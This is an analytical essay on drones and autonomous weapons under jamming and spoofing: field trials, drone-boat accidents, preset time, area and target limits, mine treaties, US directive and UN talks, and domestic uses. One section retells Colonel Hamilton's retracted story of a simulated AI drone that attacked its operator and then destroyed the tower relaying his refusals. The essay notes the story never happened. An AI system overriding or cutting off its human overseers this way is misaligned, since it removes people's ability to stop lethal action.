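The drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter that police forces used. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* explains that the drone's navigation system used an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors as well as satellite signals, and that much larger commercial drones had similar equipment. The extra sensors did not protect the Hornet Mini from spoofing, and encrypting the operator's orders would not have either.

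The conditions favoured the attackers. Homeland Security had required the team to bring all its own equipment, including the target drone, so the researchers knew which model they would face. The drone was hovering, and SecurityWeek reported that a test on a moving drone from 10 kilometres away was not planned until the following year. Civilian satellite signals are also unencrypted, as Statesman's *UT Researchers Demonstrate Vulnerability of Civilian Drones to Hacking* (2012) points out, whereas military receivers can use encrypted ones. The demonstration makes Iran's story about the captured American RQ-170 a little more believable, but it is weak evidence about a military aircraft in flight.

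### A second link for a jammed robot

*Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly a ground robot could regain a jammed link. The small wheeled robot drove two laps of a one-metre square, at 60 seconds a lap, while a computer sent it commands over Wi-Fi. Eight seconds after the start, a fixed transmitter two to four metres away jammed the robot's Wi-Fi channel for five seconds.

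The researchers compared three ways of switching the robot to another frequency band. Two used a single radio, which had to leave one network, find the other and log in again. The third, called network failover, kept two radios connected on different bands, so the robot's computer only had to redirect its traffic from one to the other. The last column below shows how far a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel during each recovery.

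| Method | Average recovery time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One radio, fixed alarm threshold | 6.0 seconds | 167 metres |
| One radio, alarm trained by machine learning | 2.5 seconds | 71 metres |
| Two radios, alarm trained by machine learning | 0.141 seconds | 4 metres |

Adding a second radio to a robot that already had a trained alarm and one radio cut its path error from 2.84 to 0.60 centimetres, or by 78.9%. This figure does not measure the gain over an undefended robot. By the paper's own figures, the worst lap with two radios had a larger error (0.88 centimetres) than the best lap with one (0.70 centimetres), although the paper states the opposite. The average gain is large but comes from only 15 runs.

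The 141 milliseconds are counted from the alarm, so they leave out the time needed to notice the jamming. Barajas and colleagues put detection at about 0.6 seconds for the fixed threshold, although the formula they print gives a far shorter time. They report no detection time for the trained alarm. If the trained alarm also took 0.6 seconds, the robot would have lost its link for about three quarters of a second. With the fixed threshold and one radio, recovery took longer than the five-second burst of jamming, so the robot might have done as well by waiting.

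The jammer was also easy to escape because it sent a steady tone on one band. Both radios connected to the same router, so an enemy who jammed both bands or disabled the router would have cut both links. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a jammer that follows the link from band to band. Their result is good evidence that a spare link works best when it is already connected, but it does not show how long the spare would last against someone looking for it.

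### Guidance modules against a moving vehicle

In September 2026 Ukraine announced the results of a trial of terminal guidance run by its Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's programme for new defence technology. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the trial as the first large test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

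Seven manufacturers entered multirotor drones that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

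The ministry did not publish the number of hits, but the pass rule allows a rough estimate. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of passing = 3p² − 2p³

Assuming for simplicity that all seven products were equally good, the results would be:

| Hit rate per attempt | Chance that one manufacturer passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
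|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% |

Six passes would be surprising if the drones hit only half the time. The result fits the 70 to 80% hit rate that developers and soldiers had claimed for combat, but a true rate of 60% could easily have produced it too. The trial is stronger evidence against one developer's claim in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. By September 2026, several manufacturers' drones could recognise a moving vehicle at that distance, at least when the drones were fairly large and flown on a test range.

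The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. The increase is not evidence that each drone became more accurate, because the count can rise simply when units fly more guided drones.

The ministry did not mention jamming or orders to stop. It stressed that a person still decides whether to strike, but the scoring covered only what happened after that decision, so a drone that ignored every order to break off could have passed. The organisers could have tested for this fairly easily by adding a flight with a stop order halfway through the final approach, since the drones, pilots and vehicle were already on the range.

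### Drone boats that failed without an enemy

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, although nobody was attacking them. Crews worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes. Four sailors wrote afterwards that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

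Anduril replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow several vessels to shore, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company complained about journalists picking a few setbacks out of the thousands of tests it runs each year. The complaint is reasonable as a point about how often a single machine fails, but it is less reassuring about a fleet, because machines with the same software can fail together.

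The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats sat idle. If each of 30 boats had an independent 10% chance of idling, the chance that 13 or more would idle together would be about two in a million, so the boats almost certainly idled for a common reason. One bad update can stop a whole fleet that runs the same software, whereas soldiers usually refuse orders together only after they have talked to each other or come to share a grievance.

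On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

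Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) carries a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, software from the defence company L3Harris kept the drone 80 metres from every other object, including the support boat at the other end of the tow rope. The drone pulled away, swerved from side to side and, for unclear reasons, later headed back towards the capsized boat at speed. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out of the water.

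The link worked that day, and the drone carried out a valid command that an authorised operator had sent by accident. The man in greatest danger could not take control. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. After the accident, the boats got a physical button to block such accidental commands and a clear display of their current mode. A physical lock of this kind can also stop a hijacker who has only a radio, but someone has to be at the boat to release it.

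The collision happened in July during another test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the boats' builders as Saronic and BlackSea. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both the collision and the June accident on software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

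The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea would not comment on the accidents. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

A jam-proof link would probably not have prevented any of these failures. In May the boats received inputs and rejected them, and in June a boat accepted an input that it should never have received. Preventing such accidents requires better software, clearer displays and a way for people nearby to stop the machine, whereas countering jamming requires a better link or less need for one. From the shore, though, a boat that idles because of a bug can look just like one that has lost its signal, and a crew that guesses wrong may waste hours on the wrong repair. Idling was also a poor fail-safe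 in a crowded exercise because other boats could hit a stationary one.

The same product can run into both enemy interference and technical faults. Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine because of heavy electronic warfare, and that it redesigned the Ghost in response. Its Ghost X later went into an unstable spin during training in Germany, which the company treated as a fault to find and fix. Counting both as "failed flights" would hide that an enemy caused only the Ukraine problems.

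The Navy has continued with drone boats. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) carries an announcement by the shipbuilder HII that two of its boats had completed sea tests, including government-led assessments and tests in degraded conditions. The announcement gives no failure counts and does not define "degraded". Seven companies began sea trials of other designs in summer 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). In October, Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (2026) reported the first deployment of a medium-sized drone boat.

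### The simulated attack that never took place

A much more famous American trial, described in May 2023 by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, never happened. Hamilton told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain about a simulated drone sent to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human gave the final go-ahead. As PolitiFact recounts the story, the software had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals.

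The story spread widely as a report of a real simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation took place.

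The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, even in a simulator. It can still illustrate an argument about badly chosen goals, but that argument has to be justified by its own reasoning.

### Measurements that are still missing

None of these trials measured how often an armed drone obeys an order to stop late in its attack. Organisers could test this by sending the order at different distances from the target, such as 1,000, 500, 200 and 50 metres, without warning the pilot or the manufacturer. They could repeat the flights with and without jamming and record how many drones broke off and where they came down, because a drone that turns away from a truck may hit a house. A curve of the results would show the distance at which recall stops working.

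Trials would need many flights to measure how reliably drones obey stop orders. If a drone obeys all of *n* stop orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That means a rate of up to about 10% after 30 orders without a failure, and up to about 1% after 300. If a commander recalled 1,000 drones at the start of a ceasefire, a 1% failure rate would leave about ten still attacking.

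The organisers would also need to send forged stop orders. A drone that obeyed every stop signal would get a perfect score for recall, but an enemy could ground a whole force of them with one transmitter. A buyer therefore needs to know both the share of genuine orders each design misses and the share of forged ones it accepts.

To test a design against an adaptive opponent, researchers could give a separate team one of the machines to study for several months, then have the team attack it and attack again after each repair. The recovery time in each round would be more informative than a single figure like 141 milliseconds.

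Long missions need their own tests. The jammed robot drove for at most half an hour in total across its 15 runs. The Ukrainian trial had no more than 21 flights of two kilometres, or about 25 minutes in the air at 100 kilometres an hour. A fault that appears once in ten hours would probably not have shown up in either. Reporting faults per hour, with a separate rate for the time after the link fails, would allow a fair comparison between a short attack and a long patrol.

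Trials still need to measure how many machines in a large group fail at the same moment. Organisers could give a few dozen machines the same faulty update or conflicting order and count how many stop, carry on or collide. They could also measure how long one operator takes to reach all of them, since a recall that works for one drone may be too slow for 500 on a crowded frequency.

Some armed forces may already have figures like these but would have good reason to keep them secret, because an enemy who knew the distance at which a drone stops accepting commands would also know when its pilot could no longer correct a mistake.

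## Rules that set limits of time, place and target in advance

A commander who expects to lose contact with a weapon can set limits before launch, usually on where it may attack, for how long, against what and how many times. These limits replace part of the oversight that a live link allows. They do not let the commander change an order once contact is lost, but they cap the harm that an outdated order can do.

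Hepworth and colleagues note that under mission command, commanders set rules and constraints and then monitor progress. A controller can load the rules and constraints into a machine before it leaves, but monitoring requires a link. Without one, a limit that no longer fits the situation stays in force until it expires.

### What enforces each limit and how it fails

A drone's software enforces an area limit by comparing the drone's estimated position with a stored boundary and blocking any attack outside it. An error in the estimate shifts the area in which the drone will attack. If a drone may attack inside a square ten kilometres on each side, and false satellite signals make it place itself five kilometres west of its true position, it will attack inside a square five kilometres too far east, half of which is outside the area its commander approved. Matching the terrain below against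 stored images, as the Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia could reportedly do, gives a second estimate that false satellite signals cannot alter, though snow, smoke or fresh bomb damage can spoil the match.

An area limit can also fail when the position data are perfect. A commander might draw the boundary around a fuel depot because the fields beside it are empty. If families fleeing a nearby town camp in those fields two hours later, the limit does not protect them. A shorter time limit or a person watching the scene might help.

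A time limit needs a clock and a rule for when to start it. If the clock starts when contact fails and resets whenever the link returns, intermittent jamming can keep a weapon active far longer than its commander intended. A computer that restarts after a power fault can cause the same problem unless it has saved the elapsed time.

Small clock errors can also build up. In February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile approached. The US General Accounting Office later found that a rounding error in the software's timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make the battery look for the missile in the wrong place. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. An error of that size would hardly matter to a one-hour limit, but the case shows how a fault can stay hidden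 until a system runs longer than its designers expected.

Many machines get both their position and the time from satellites. One false signal can then shift both the boundary and the deadline, so the two limits may fail together. A simple timer that starts at launch and uses no outside signal avoids this.

A target limit relies on recognition software. Someone chooses beforehand which classes of object the weapon may attack and how close a match it needs. Requiring a closer match makes the weapon attack fewer civilian vehicles, such as buses, by mistake, but it also makes the weapon miss more real targets. Decoys that look enough like real targets can fool the software even when the threshold is strict. The software can also recognise an object correctly when attacking it would be wrong, as with a tank whose crew has just surrendered.

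A cap on the number of attacks is easy to enforce in one machine and much harder in a large group. A group of 500 drones that each blow up when they attack can make up to 500 attacks. If the commander wants at most 50, the drones need a shared count, and jamming can leave them with outdated totals. The commander could instead send only 50 drones, or send all 500 but, before launch, give only 50 permission to attack. Either way, the force loses one of its permitted attacks each time the enemy shoots down one of those 50.

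### Two hundred vehicles an hour

Suppose a weapon watches a road that 200 civilian vehicles use every hour, and its software wrongly matches 0.5% of them to a military target. If it attacks whatever it matches,

expected wrong attacks = civilian vehicles per hour × hours × false-match rate

If 200 civilian vehicles pass each hour and the software correctly leaves 99.5% of them alone, it will make on average 200 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.5 wrong attacks in 30 minutes. With the same accuracy and steady traffic, it will make 24 in a day.

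A cap on attacks changes the totals. If the mistakes are independent and no military vehicles use the road, the expected numbers are:

| Time active | No cap | Cap of one attack | Cap of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The cap hardly matters over half an hour, because the weapon seldom makes enough mistakes to reach it, but over a day the cap prevents nearly all the mistakes the weapon would otherwise make.

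A cap does not reduce the share of attacks that are wrong. Suppose two military vehicles an hour also use the road and the software recognises 90% of them. It then makes 1.8 correct matches and one false match an hour, so about 36% of its attacks hit civilians. If the enemy learns about the weapon and avoids the road, the share rises to 100%.

The figure of 0.5% can mislead in other ways. Recognition software tends to repeat its mistakes. If all the false matches come from one local model of lorry that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, the average stays the same, but the weapon will attack every such lorry it sees until it reaches its cap. A camera also examines each vehicle many times. If 0.5% is the chance of error at each of ten independent looks, the chance of at least one false match per vehicle is

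1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

and the weapon would make nearly ten wrong attacks an hour.

A commander who will accept only 0.01 expected wrong attacks in half an hour needs a false-match rate of 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 30,000 civilian vehicles without one false match, in conditions much like those on the actual road. Shortening the mission or lowering the cap is far easier.

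### Mines that have to go dead

Governments dealt with a simpler version of this problem when they regulated naval mines. An automatic contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, and nobody can call it back. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking neutral ships after the fighting had ended. A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless once they had missed.

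The hour starts when control ends, so the time limit is also a fail-safe for lost contact. It limits distance too, because mines drift slowly. A mine drifting at two knots moves 3.7 kilometres in an hour and could threaten ships within an area of about 43 square kilometres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 31,400 square kilometres, some 730 times as large. A one-hour rule for drones would therefore also need a limit on area.

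The Hague rule had large gaps. Countries that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. For mines that stayed anchored, the parties promised to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they were to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed, which would make up for the lost supervision by keeping people away from the mines.

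The landmine rules are more exact. They are in a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must disable at least 99% of those.

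The protocol gives a battery as an example of such a back-up. Once the battery runs down, the mine can no longer fire, even if a broken self-destruct timer has left it live. This requires no clock, signal or software. Fuel and batteries limit flying drones in much the same way, but a drone that lands beside a road to wait for a vehicle uses little power and can stay dangerous for much longer.

Hand-placed mines do not need these mechanisms if the army fences, marks and guards the minefield. Under the protocol, either supervision or a preset limit is therefore enough.

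Most states later decided that a time limit was not enough. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines even if they deactivate themselves, since they can still kill a child before they do. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

### The American directive from 2012 to 2026

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons excludes mines and gives no figure for any limit. The 2012 version called for testing to ensure that weapons completed their attacks in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that could not do so had to break off or "seek" further input from a person before continuing. The 2023 version extended the requirement to geographic area and other relevant constraints, and changed "seek" to "obtain". A weapon that reaches its limit without a working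 link cannot obtain that input, so it has to end the attack.

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Department of Defense cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". He also considers the testing requirement softer than it was. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons kept to these limits, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

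The limits can still be very wide. They depend on what commanders and operators intend, so a month-long patrol over a whole province could comply if that was the plan. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw the revision mainly as a clearer review procedure that imposed no major new restrictions on developing such weapons.

The two versions differ most visibly on lost communications. The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets after losing contact. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the old rule was one of the conditions for skipping a review by three senior officials, and those officials could arguably still approve a weapon that broke it. The 2023 text also lets a semi-autonomous weapon skip the review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone built to choose its own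 targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it could not skip the review.

The department lost a plain design instruction that an engineer could check by switching off a transmitter. Neither version has a separate rule for fully autonomous weapons that lose contact.

Another change made supervision more dependent on the link. Under the 2012 policy, a supervised defensive weapon could skip senior review only if it protected a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, aircraft or ship. People were therefore close by and, as Scharre notes, could shut it down by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that defend a base over a network from somewhere else, and weapons that protect unmanned vehicles. These may attack only equipment. But if an enemy jams the network, a supervisor miles away has no manual way to shut the weapon down.

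The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the general requirement to keep attacks within a set time and area, but fewer people would check that a weapon that skipped the review met this requirement.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the deadline passed on 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The department may be late, or it may have finished the new version without releasing it.

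Under the order, the update should help the department adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The order doesn't mention time or area, so the update could keep, tighten or remove the limits added in 2023.

A yearly revision could also change rules that refer to the directive. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract with the department, which bars the use of the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If only department policy required human control, the department could lift the restriction by changing that policy, without amending the contract.

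### The Red Cross position and the UN draft

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict the situations in which armies use them, for instance to places without civilians. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them in time, which requires a working link in addition to the preset limits.

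The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, is less demanding. It says that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. It gives no figures, although states had agreed on limits of 30 and 120 days for mines under the same convention.

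On recall, the draft asks states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a drone with no receiver and a one-hour self-destruct timer would satisfy this clause, even though its controller could not stop it during that hour. The landmine protocol similarly let armies choose between guarding a minefield and using mines that deactivate themselves.

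The draft also says that the weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its mission parameters, including through learning during the mission, unless a person is involved. Without this rule, the other limits would mean little because the weapon could change them itself. But the word "significant" leaves room for argument, because several small changes can add up to a large one.

Another clause would restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Taken literally, this would rule out attacks on soldiers, as the Red Cross wants, but it is unlikely that every government taking part read it that way.

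The draft introduces all these measures with the words "States should", but uses stronger language for its prohibitions. For example, it would prohibit any use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Preset limits are one way to meet that standard, but even a fully binding treaty could leave the list of limits as advice.

The texts compare as follows:

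| Text | Time | Area | Targets and number of attacks | When control or contact ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague convention, 1907 (unanchored mines) | One hour after control ends | None | None | Mine becomes harmless |
| Landmine protocol, 1996 (scattered anti-personnel mines) | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 | No fixed size | No cap | Same timers apply |
| US directive, 2012 | As commanders intend | None | No cap | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms pick no new targets |
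| US directive, 2023 | As commanders intend | As commanders intend | No cap | No separate rule |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Limited, no figure | Limited, no figure | Both limited, no figures | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar |

The UN draft covers the most kinds of limit, and the Hague convention is the strictest about time. Both the draft and the mine rules belong to the law of armed conflict, so other law would apply if a government used the same machines against a protest in peacetime.

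### Consensus in September, compromise in November

States continued revising the draft in 2026. At a session in March, Varella reports, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak. The wording matters for preset limits because a commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests some power to step in afterwards.

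Support for moving to negotiations grew from 42 countries, which made a joint statement in September 2025, to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of the 128. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

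On 5 September the expert group adopted a text by consensus. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it overnight. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it defines the weapons and describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the group's final report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The text was revised for months, so the adopted limits may differ from those in the December draft.

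The adopted text did not settle what should happen next. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair had told delegates earlier in the year that he did not expect to include recommendations in the report and would leave that decision to the convention's review conference in November.

That conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an international instrument. Only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

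About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

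Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. It has a point, since that law applies in full under the December draft. But general law also applied to mines, and states still found it useful to set specific limits of one hour, 30 days and 120 days. Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules were made for people who judge each attack as it comes. With a preset limit, someone must make that judgement hours earlier, and the general rules set no maximum for how much earlier.

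The United States preferred voluntary norms. Governments can agree on these sooner and revise them as the technology changes, much as the White House now wants for Directive 3000.09. But a government can also drop a voluntary limit in the middle of a war, when it is most tempted to. Publishing any figure also creates a military problem, because an enemy who knows that every drone stops working after an hour can hide for an hour. States could avoid this problem by agreeing on the kinds of limit and keeping the values secret, but then outsiders could not tell whether a limit was ten minutes or ten days.

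Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention. The Ottawa treaty came about this way after the 1996 landmine protocol disappointed its critics. A treaty negotiated this way could be much stronger, but the countries with the most autonomous weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Ottawa treaty.

### Checking a limit from outside

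Signatures and votes are evidence of what governments will accept in public, but not of how their weapons operate. Consensus is weak evidence even of acceptance, because it requires only that nobody objects. A country can accept a limit and still build weapons that violate it. A country that rejects every treaty may still set strict limits to keep its drones from hitting its own troops.

Mines are easier to check than drones. If inspectors test 3,000 mines after 120 days and none still works, they can be about 95% confident that the batch meets the one-in-1,000 rule. A drone's one-hour limit may be a single line of software, and its owner can load a different version after the inspectors leave. Sealed flight records could show how long a drone had been active, but only if the drone survived and its owner handed over the records.

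Physical limits are harder to change in secret than software limits. Inspectors can measure a battery or a fuel tank and count warheads, and a drone that carries fuel for 30 minutes cannot patrol for a day, whatever its software allows. But an army also cannot extend that drone's range when it needs to, so the limits that outsiders can check most easily are also among the hardest for an army to accept.

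## Case evidence from policing, occupation and repression

A government that uses unmanned machines against people on its own territory usually controls the airwaves, unlike either army at the front in Ukraine. It licenses the radio spectrum, owns or supervises the phone networks and can jail anyone who switches on a jammer. If nobody can break the link between the machines and their operators, the government has much less need for onboard autonomy.

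There is a good case that link vulnerability matters little at home. Protesters rarely have jammers, and police drones tend to fly close to their pilots. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone receives a signal from 500 metres away 400 times as strongly as one sent from ten kilometres away by the same transmitter. A jammer has to be much stronger or closer to drown out the nearer pilot. The government can also cut off everyone else's phone service, which makes it hard for its opponents to coordinate.

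This reasoning is strongest when the opponent is an unarmed crowd, and weaker when it is an armed group, a foreign state or an insider who runs part of the network.

### Crowds without jammers

Mass protests broke out in Iran on 28 December 2025, and police used drones to identify people taking part. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* describes a police video in which drones hover outside apartment windows to find residents chanting slogans. Security forces then put warning stickers on doors and arrested some residents. The state controlled the drones' links, and there seem to be no reports of protesters jamming them. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no jamming occurred, since police would be unlikely to publicise the loss of a drone and most witnesses were soon offline.

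Iran used the drones for surveillance, and people did the shooting. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International, describes security forces using rifles and shotguns loaded with metal pellets. A United Nations expert estimated in January that government forces had killed at least 5,000 civilians, according to Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026). Iran is therefore fairly good evidence that a state can keep surveillance drones over a crowd, but it provides little evidence about armed drones.

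Crowds can also attack a drone without interfering with its control link. In 2019, protesters in Santiago, Chile, appeared to bring down a police drone by aiming dozens of laser pointers at it. Onboard autonomy would not necessarily protect against this, because software that steers by camera also needs a clear image.

The Iranian government did not control the Starlink satellite network, so it tried to jam it. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) cites internet rights groups' reports of military-grade mobile jammers. Iran later said it had neutralised Starlink during the protests, according to AFP's *Accès internet* (2026). "Neutralised" is probably too strong, because Filter Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) found that terminals inside the country still connected thousands of people.

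The jamming also shows what a damaged link can still do. Filter Watch (2026), which monitors Iranian internet controls, cited an analyst's estimate that Starlink users lost between 30% and 80% of their data packets. Video calls fail at such rates, but a short message can get through if the system keeps resending it. If 80% of packets disappear, and each loss is independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* copies of an order arrives = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

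The chance that at least one copy of the order gets through is about 89% for ten copies and 99% for twenty. The real chance would be lower, because jamming often comes in bursts that wipe out many copies at once. A pilot could not steer by video over such a link but could probably still call the machine back. A designer who cares about recall could therefore have a drone keep listening for a short stop order long after the video has failed.

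### The guns on the Gaza border

Israel had lined its barrier with Gaza with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. It also largely controlled which radio frequencies Palestinian networks in Gaza could use. Hamas began its attack on 7 October 2023 by disabling much of the barrier's equipment, mostly without jamming. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* (2023) describes drones bombing communications towers, surveillance centres and the guns while snipers shot out cameras. The attackers broke through the fence in an estimated 30 places, and the assault killed more than 1,200 people.

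Hamas's armed wing published pictures showing small drones with explosives landing on the generators at the base of the towers, according to INSS's *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that such drones cost as little as $6,500 each, while the fence cost $1 billion.

The Israeli army controlled the link to the guns, but control of the spectrum does not protect equipment from physical attack, such as the bombing of a generator. Most of the failures were in hardware, including the power supply, the towers, the cameras and some of the guns. The Middle East Institute reports one case of jamming, which blocked communications from an Israeli headquarters near Gaza and was meant to stop it from raising the alarm. The army denied rumours of a cyberattack.

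The attackers also reached the people who watched the border. Rockets drove soldiers at the Nahal Oz base into shelters, and a lookout who survived said that about 30 gunmen then held the base for seven hours. A remote link is useless when nobody is at the controls. Attackers who storm a base that controls many machines can also try to take them over from its consoles, without having to break into the radio link, though nothing in these accounts suggests that the gunmen tried to fire Israeli guns this way.

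Autonomous guns would not have needed the towers or the soldiers at the consoles, but they would still have needed working cameras and barrels, and the attackers targeted both. On every other day, such guns would have had to tell attackers from farmers or protesters near the fence with nobody checking. Posting more soldiers there would have been a simpler precaution. The army had few at the border, partly because it had moved forces to the West Bank and partly because it trusted the barrier. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* also blames overreliance on technology, along with incompetence and the dehumanisation of Palestinians.

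Anonymous officials supplied much of this account within days of the attack, and Hamas chose which videos to publish. It is still unclear how many guns lost their link and how many the attackers destroyed directly.

### Jammers in criminal hands

Criminals are much more likely than protesters to own jammers. *Mexican cartels using devices to disrupt U.S. drones* describes a US Border Patrol alert, obtained by NewsNation, which warned that the Cartel del Noreste was using jammers against American surveillance drones. The best of the devices had a range of about a mile, enough to cover roughly eight square kilometres. The American agencies controlled the link to their drones, but the jammers drowned it out. According to the alert, a drone that lost its signal would crash.

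That may describe the worst case, since many commercial drones can fly home after losing contact. But some jammers also block satellite navigation. Latin Times' *Sinaloa Cartel Faction La Mayiza Reportedly Using Military-Grade Anti-Drone Technology* describes a rifle-shaped device that can disrupt a drone's control, navigation and video at once. Mexican security sources said the faction had exploited legal loopholes to get it.

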